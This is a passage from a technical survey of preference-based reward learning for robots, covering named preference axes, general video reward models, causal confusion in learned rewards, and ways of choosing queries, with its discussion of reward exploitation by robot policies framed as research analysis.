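For tests on a real WidowX arm, Hirota and colleagues collected 321 trajectories of the arm reaching for a spoon near a pan, and 496 sentences that they expanded with a language model. In one study, 10 people each gave 20 suggestions and answered 20 ordinary comparisons. They rated the behaviour learned from suggestions significantly higher over the course of the session. Suggestions took 11% less time per answer despite the typing, because people only had to watch one trajectory. Eight of the 10 people found comparisons convenient,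 and six found suggestions convenient.

In a second study with 10 people, ratings were slightly higher when the trajectories were chosen actively, but the difference was not statistically significant. The robot had only 32 trajectories to show, so 20 random ones covered most of them. The program used a reward that was linear in the learned features to choose the trajectories, then trained a neural reward on the answers.

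The method depends on features the researchers chose. To match sentences with pairs of trajectories, they wrote formulas for the arm's speed, its distance from the pan, and how well it picked up the spoon. The person can type anything, but Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can use feedback only about objects from the pre-training data. For example, a comment about a cat would have no reliable effect.

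### Preferences along named dimensions

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) still have people compare pairs of videos, but ask several questions about each pair. For example, a robot plating a piece of toast might pick it up with its gripper, which is unhygienic, or use the spatula and drop it. It is hard to say which attempt is better overall, but easy to say which is more hygienic and which leaves the toast in better condition. The person compares the two videos on each of these criteria and can name new ones.

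One reward model scores all the axes. It starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, which already relates images to text. Its input is frames from two cameras and a question such as "What is the score for speed?" Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to each axis separately. The model scores each moment using everything up to that point, so it can in principle distinguish a second wipe of a table from an unwanted third one.

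To train the policy, the program labels every recorded trajectory with its scores on all the axes. A pre-trained robot control model then learns to reproduce each trajectory given those scores. After training, the user specifies high scores and the policy produces matching behaviour.

Torne and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a real Franka arm, giving each method 20 attempts per task. The table compares it both with imitating the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts, and with learning from a similar number of ordinary "which is better overall" answers (somewhat fewer for the shorts task).

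| Task | Pairs compared | Named axes | Imitating successes | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | 325 | 94% | 65% | 77% |
| Plating toast | 295 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| Folding shorts | 239 | 55% | 25% | 30% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | 250 | 81% | 29% | 19% |

These are some of the best real-robot results in this literature, and people gave the answers. But the counts understate the effort. The toast task took 1,477 answers on 295 pairs, or about five per pair. Each answer took a little over half as long as an ordinary comparison, so judging a pair took about 2.7 times as long as one. Three of the tasks also started from 100 to 148 demonstrations, and all four relied on the large datasets behind the two pre-trained models.

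In a simulated task, the robot had to put a nut on one of two pegs. The demonstrations included fast and slow movements to the left peg but only slow ones to the right. When the user asked for a fast movement to the right peg, the robot moved there faster than in any demonstration. This is evidence that separate axes help a robot combine things it has learned. Torne and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each task, so the result doesn't show that the reward model works on an unfamiliar task.

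### Are named axes features again?

In most of these experiments, someone chose the axes beforehand. Torne and colleagues did so for three of the four real tasks. For the toast task, people named their own axes and came up with 41 different labels, but the policy used only five axes. The policy has no score for a property that nobody names, such as the distance to the cat.

These axes are still less restrictive than an engineer's features. The model learns the hygiene score from people's answers, so nobody has to write a formula or install a sensor for it. The score for speed can peak at a person's ideal speed, or depend on whether somebody is nearby, without the extra features that a linear method would need. People can also add axes after seeing what the robot does. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, they first judged whether each fold happened, and later judged wrinkles and alignment.

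However, the method doesn't learn how much the person cares about each axis. Separate answers about speed and hygiene don't show how much hygiene the person would give up for speed. The user has to set a target score for every axis, and Torne and colleagues leave choosing targets automatically to future work. One advantage of targets over weights is that a user can ask for middling scores on two axes at once. This could produce a compromise such as the route between the two tables, which no weighted sum would choose.

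Linear methods are designed to learn these trade-offs. A robot could learn the score for each axis from named preferences, then learn the weights from a few comparisons of overall quality. With 5 to 10 axes, learning the weights would take at least about 14 to 30 perfect answers, by the earlier estimate. *Freeform Preference Learning* doesn't test this combination. The closest method it tests averaged the scores with equal weights and did much worse in simulation, but that method also trained the policy differently, so the averaging may not have been the cause.

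### Reward models for many tasks

Hejna and Sadigh's pre-training transfers only between tasks that describe the robot's state and actions in the same way. A reward model that takes video and a written instruction as input avoids this restriction, and several groups published such models in 2026. These groups aim to build a single model that can score a new task without new answers from people.

*RoboReward* (2026) introduces a training dataset, a benchmark of real-robot recordings with human-checked labels, and two reward models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The larger one was the most accurate of 22 models on the benchmark, ahead of much larger general-purpose models, whose accuracy varied widely between robots and scenes. In simulation and on real robots, more accurate reward models led to better reinforcement learning, and even small mistakes in the reward could affect what the robot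 learned. *RoboReward* leaves long tasks with several stages for future work.

*Robometer* (2026) introduces a model that estimates, for each frame of a video, how much of the task the robot has completed and whether it has succeeded. The model is also trained on comparisons between whole trajectories, which resemble preference queries but don't require new answers from the user.

A model that ignores the image and only reports what share of the video has played would do very well on recordings in which the robot steadily completes the task, but it would also give a rising reward to a robot that stands still. For this reason, the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that benchmarks made up only of steady successes can't show whether a model recognises progress or just tracks the passing of time.

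Results on unfamiliar tasks and settings are mixed. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) tests whether a model trained on opening a drawer can score closing one, and calls this generalisation challenging with its small dataset. *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark, keeps the task goals the same but changes the robot or the environment. On one measure of progress tracking, without any examples, RoboFAC-7B scored 27 with new robots and 6 in new environments. ProcVLM-2B scored higher, at 54 and 46.

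Even a perfect model of this kind would not capture a particular person's preferences, which preference learning aims to find. It could detect that the coffee has reached the table, but it could not determine how far that person wants the cup to stay from the laptop. Torne and colleagues likewise object that rewards based on progress do not account for how the robot carries out the task. A general reward model is probably most useful as the rough reward in a residual model, with the person's answers supplying the correction.

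### Who pays for the earlier data

In the experiments so far, pre-training has mostly moved the work from the person to whoever collects the earlier data. Hejna and Sadigh's method saves about 15,500 answers per Meta-World task compared with PEBBLE's full budgets. At that rate, it would take about 97 new tasks to save as many answers as the 1.5 million used in pre-training. If people had to give all 1.5 million, they would need 1,250 to 2,100 hours.

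A program can answer the pre-training questions with almost no human effort if it has the correct reward for every earlier task, as it did in these experiments. But preference learning is meant to avoid the work of writing those rewards. Hejna and Sadigh suggest preferring the behaviour of a policy trained for the task over that of policies trained for other tasks. This would remove the need for written rewards, although somebody would still have to produce the policies.

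A company that sells thousands of similar robots can justify the cost more easily, because it can spread the cost over all of them and each customer only has to answer a few dozen questions. A laboratory with one unusual task has nobody to share the cost with and may have no related data. A short list of features or a rough hand-written reward is likely to be cheaper for that laboratory.

Pre-training also doesn't give the person the full flexibility of a neural network. After 64 answers, most of what the network rewards still comes from the earlier tasks. Enough answers could change this, but then pre-training would no longer reduce the number of questions. The engineer also has to test which behaviors the network still rewards because of those tasks, such as grasping the door handle first.

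## Whether a more flexible reward learns the right objective

A learned reward can be wrong because the model can't represent what the person wants. For example, a weighted sum with speed as its only feature can't favour a moderate speed. Even when the model can represent what the person wants, other rewards may fit their answers equally well, and the program may choose one of those instead. A more flexible model makes the first problem rarer but the second worse, because more rewards fit the same answers.

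### Slow and upright

Suppose that in every query, the robot carries the coffee slowly and upright in one trajectory, and fast and tilted in the other. Slowness and uprightness are each 1 or 0. The feature difference ψ is then always (1, 1), and the difference in reward is

w · ψ = w₁ + w₂

The answers can determine only this sum. With weights of (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), the person has the same 0.88 chance of picking the slow, upright trajectory. More answers of this kind can't make any of the three more likely than the others, although with weights of (2, 0) the robot's reward wouldn't depend on whether the coffee spills.

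With a linear reward, the engineer can easily notice this by checking whether ψ ever changes direction, and can fix it by adding a question that compares a fast, upright trajectory with a slow, tilted one. This question has ψ = (−1, 1), so the reward difference is w₂ − w₁. Under the three pairs of weights, the probability that the person picks the fast, upright trajectory is 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. If the person makes no mistakes, one answer shows which weight is larger. A program that maximises information gain finds this question automatically, because its expected gain is about 0.32 bits, while another question of the old kind would give zero. This assumes that the robot can carry the cup both ways.

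A neural network can fit the original answers in many more ways. The table shows four of them.

| What the network rewards | Slow, upright | Fast, tilted | Fast, upright | Slow, tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Slow only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both together | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The new question distinguishes "upright only" from "slow only", but "both together" and "either one" each predict that the two answers are equally likely, so telling those two apart requires another question. The network also receives the joint angles. If the elbow happens to be lower in all the slow trajectories, the network may learn to reward a low elbow, and an engineer who never thought about elbows won't know to ask about them. Ensemble disagreement can be used to find such a question, but only if the networks have learned different rewards.

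The linear model has fewer possibilities to eliminate because it rules out "both together" and "either one" in advance. If the person has one of those two preferences, the model has ruled out the right objective.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues studied this ambiguity with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). Causal confusion means that a learned reward depends on something that merely accompanies what the person wants. They recorded an expert policy with different amounts of random movement added, and a simulated teacher compared every pair of recordings, giving 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons per task. They trained a neural reward on these comparisons, tested it on 1,770 comparisons of new recordings, then trained a policy on it for a million time steps. The table shows the results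 with the most data.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with a two-joint arm | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch on a person's arm | 93% | 1% | 97% |

Poor policy training doesn't explain the failures. In the reaching task, measured by the learned reward, the policy trained on that reward scored 45, while the far better policy trained on the true reward scored only 3. More comparisons raised success in feeding from 6% to 60% but helped very little with the other two tasks.

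The feeding robot moved the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the mouth, positive in front of the face. The true reward includes −|x|, the negative of the spoon's distance from the mouth, but the network learned something closer to −x. The two are equal whenever the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in most of the recordings. At 10 centimetres behind the mouth, −|x| is −10 and −x is +10. The network was flexible enough to represent a distance, but it learned a nearly linear function of the coordinate. An engineer who had listed distance to the mouth as a feature would have avoided this error.

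Tien and colleagues then removed irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and joint speeds. This greatly improved reaching but didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward needs. With plenty of data, larger networks steadily improved feeding, but not the other tasks. In one comparison, a larger network matched the true reward better than a smaller one on the recorded behaviour, but worse on the trained policy's behaviour.

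Mistakes in the answers also did harm that the accuracy figures did not show. In one set of runs, a teacher that followed the Bradley-Terry model answered wrongly less than 3% of the time. Policies trained on answers from this kind of teacher did far worse than those trained on perfect answers, even though the learned rewards predicted new comparisons at least as well.

In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward network, so the learned reward couldn't respond to it. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, even though it couldn't observe the food either.

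The scratching task is the best evidence for hand-made features. The network received everything it needed to work out whether the robot had scratched the itch, but it failed to learn this even with more data, a larger network, perfect answers and no irrelevant inputs. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added an input that indicated whether a scratch had happened.

These experiments don't show that neural rewards usually fail. Christiano and colleagues and the PEBBLE team trained good policies on neural rewards. They asked questions throughout training, while Tien and colleagues collected most of their comparisons beforehand. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues added comparisons of the latest policy's behaviour over 50 rounds, but the results stayed poor. On a simulated running robot, whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, their learned reward was roughly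 right with 7,140 comparisons or more. They didn't train a linear reward on the same answers, so the study can't show how much better a linear reward would have done.

### Why training a policy finds the errors

Suppose a robot can perform 1,000 behaviours, and the learned reward ranks 999 of them correctly but gives the worst one the highest score. Only 0.2% of random pairs include that behaviour, so the reward predicts 99.8% of comparisons correctly. But a robot that maximises this reward will always perform the worst behaviour.

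Small errors have a similar effect. Suppose all the behaviours are equally good, and the learned scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score among 10 behaviours is too high by 1.5, and the highest among 1,000 by 3.2. A more thorough search therefore finds behaviour with a more inflated score.

Training a policy also leads the robot into situations that the answers didn't cover. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Fast movement and high reward were slightly correlated in the recordings, so the network learned a small bonus for joint speed. A bonus of 0.01 per unit of speed hardly matters when a person compares speeds of 2 and 5, but at a speed of 1,000 it adds 10 points.

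Tien and colleagues tried to remedy this by penalising the policy for leaving the recorded behaviour, using a second network to estimate how unusual each state and action was. Performance got even worse because the policy learned to exploit errors in the penalty as well.

### Training a fresh policy on the same reward

Most deep methods train the reward and the policy together. A good final policy may therefore depend on the sequence of rewards used during training, and the final reward alone may not be enough to train a policy for the task. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the learned reward and training a new policy on it from scratch.

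They varied how long the simulated running robot's original policy practised between rounds of questions, from 1 million time steps in total to 8 million, and kept the number of comparisons the same. With more practice, the original policy got better, but new policies trained on the frozen reward got worse. This is probably because a well-practised robot mostly produces good segments, so the answers contain little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new policy starts with random movements, where the reward gives poor guidance.

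This happened on a task whose true reward is essentially linear in the network's inputs, so a linear reward function could have represented it, and would have applied the same weights to clumsy and skilled movements.

McKinney and colleagues also built a small two-room environment where the true reward came from staying in the inner room. The original policy rarely went outside, so the network's rewards there were largely arbitrary and sometimes higher than any in the inner room. New policies trained on a single network often went outside because of these false rewards. Averaging the rewards from five networks solved the problem in this environment because their errors partly cancelled out. Both environments are simple, though, and McKinney and colleagues say that averaging may not work on larger problems.

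Newer results are more encouraging for methods that correct an existing reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on repaired rewards performed nearly optimally in traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic management. In glucose monitoring, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

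Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that the policy learns the right goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always on the right during training, so agents may learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin. An engineer therefore has to test the reward and the policy separately, and in settings that differ from training.

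### Colour instead of size

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much like the slow-and-upright example. A simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red during training. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how often the learned reward still favoured the right trajectory.

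With object positions and other state variables as input, accuracy on the picking task fell from 98% to 54%. With images, it fell from 83% to 17%, so the reward usually favoured the wrong cube. Accuracy on the cube-pulling task with images fell from 100% to 5%. In tests by Hwang and colleagues using state variables, methods without their correction improved only slightly as the number of queries per task rose from 200 to 2,000.

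Their remedy is to record a reason with each answer, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a list of numbers m, and a network turns each trajectory into a list φ of the same length. The program then takes out the part of φ that points in the direction of m:

φ_reason = (φ · m / |m|²) m

Training makes this part explain the person's choice and discourages the rest from doing so. With images and two tasks, accuracy on picking after the colour swap rose from 17% to 71%. With four tasks it reached 96%, but part of that gain came from more varied data, because the larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two. A network trained on all four tasks without reasons already reached 53%.

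A program generated all the reasons in these experiments, and they always named the right cause. People might give vague or incomplete reasons, but they may not have to give many. Accuracy on the picking task with state variables was still 78% when only a quarter of the answers came with a reason.

A similar confusion occurs in reward models meant for many tasks. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three such models with people's judgements of real robot videos. The models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs correctly when the robot picked up and placed objects, but only 52% to 62% when it used tools. Guessing would give 50%. In one video, the robot was supposed to lift a lid without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three models kept giving high rewards. Tian and colleagues attribute this to training data that consists mostly of successes, in which progress and good execution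 nearly always occur together. When they showed one model videos of real failures as examples, its agreement with people improved.

### Linear rewards can mislead too

A robot can exploit a linear reward just as it can exploit a neural one. If the features include distance to the person but not distance to the cat, the trajectory with the highest reward may pass through the cat's bed to gain another centimetre of clearance from the person. McKinney and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about objectives that omit some of the things people care about. Under assumptions similar to diminishing returns, maximising such an objective can produce behaviour that is arbitrarily bad by the true one.

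Linear rewards also pick up accidental patterns. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) learn a linear reward from demonstrations and warn that a robot may learn to avoid laptops when the person meant to keep liquids away from electronics. Even perfectly accurate weights for the laptop may give no guidance about a tablet. Merker and colleagues' work shows that demonstrators who neglect a feature can also mislead a linear learner.

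GIFT keeps the learned reward fixed and uses a language model to infer the intent behind the demonstrations and to determine whether a new object plays the same role as one from training. For example, a tablet would count as a laptop, and a wooden bowl as irrelevant. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, GIFT worked better than matching objects by appearance or name similarity. Amin and colleagues also tested it on a real Franka arm. The method makes a linear reward more useful in new settings, although a wrong guess about the intent would carry over to every new object.

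### Inspecting a learned reward

Because people can read the weights of a linear reward, an engineer can spot a robot that gives no weight to keeping the cup upright. But the average weights can be misleading. In the slow-and-upright example, the three candidates average to (1, 1), which looks as if the person cares equally about both features, even though the answers only showed that the weights add up to 2. To see this, the engineer would have to look at the whole posterior, in which one weight goes up whenever the other goes down.

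Feature names can also mislead. In Merker and colleagues' robot test, the "distance to the stove" was the distance to the centre of the cooktop.

Engineers can inspect a neural reward with a saliency map, which shows how much the reward changes when each input changes slightly. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) applied saliency maps to rewards learned in simple grid worlds and Atari games. In one grid world, the learned reward closely matched the true one on the training data, but the map suggested that the network was computing something else. When the researchers changed the environment, the learned reward differed considerably from the true one.

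Tien and colleagues used saliency maps to explain why their learned rewards failed. In the feeding task, the effect of the spoon's position on the reward should have reversed once the spoon passed the mouth, but it stayed almost constant. In the reaching task, the effect of joint speed was small, so the problem became clear only when they also plotted how much each input varied while the trained policy ran. An engineer may therefore have to train a policy before finding out which parts of the map matter.

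### Choosing questions by behaviour

Information gain measures uncertainty about the reward's parameters, but different parameters can lead to the same behaviour. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that a program should ask only about differences that matter where the robot will work. They choose the question that is expected to maximise

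E[f(R_w, R_w′)]

where w and w′ are two sets of parameters drawn from the posterior after the answer, and f measures how well the two rewards agree. For example, f can compare how they rank a set of trajectories from the new setting, or which answers they predict there.

Suppose the robot will only carry the cup slowly and upright or fast and tilted. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) then rank every trajectory the same way, so the program does not need to distinguish them. If another robot can also carry the cup fast and upright, or slowly and tilted, the three rewards rank its trajectories differently, and a question that separates speed from tilt becomes useful.

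Ellis and colleagues build on earlier work by Wilde and others, who look for two plausible rewards where the best trajectory under each scores poorly under the other, and show the person both trajectories. The person then sees behaviour that a robot would actually choose, which should help to catch exploitation. But the program has to find the best trajectory for every reward it considers, which may take too long on a complex robot. Ellis and colleagues avoid this by comparing rewards on a fixed set of trajectories.

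They tested it against information gain with simulated answers, about 95% of them correct:

| Test | Learned from | Transferred to | Form of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 15 random features | The same features, 10 of them with a different distribution | Linear |
| Feeding robot | Sawyer arm | Jaco arm | Negative distance to an unknown goal |
| Writing quality | Reddit comments about pets' health | Reddit comments about philosophy | Linear |

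The new method did better in all three tests. Ellis and colleagues say in their introduction that it outperforms the previous best method by up to 85% in learning rewards that transfer to new domains. They don't say which test or measure this figure comes from, and they report the results as curves of agreement scores. The figure doesn't mean that a person answers 85% fewer questions or that a robot succeeds 85% more often. The researchers didn't train any policies on the learned rewards, so it is unclear how much the better agreement would improve a robot's behaviour.

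The feeding test shows that the method isn't limited to linear rewards. But the program was given a reward based on distance and only had to learn where the goal was, which is much easier than training a network with thousands of parameters. Ellis and colleagues leave neural rewards for future work. Someone also has to supply trajectories that represent the new setting. If none of them shows a cup moving fast while upright, the program will again treat slowness and uprightness as interchangeable.
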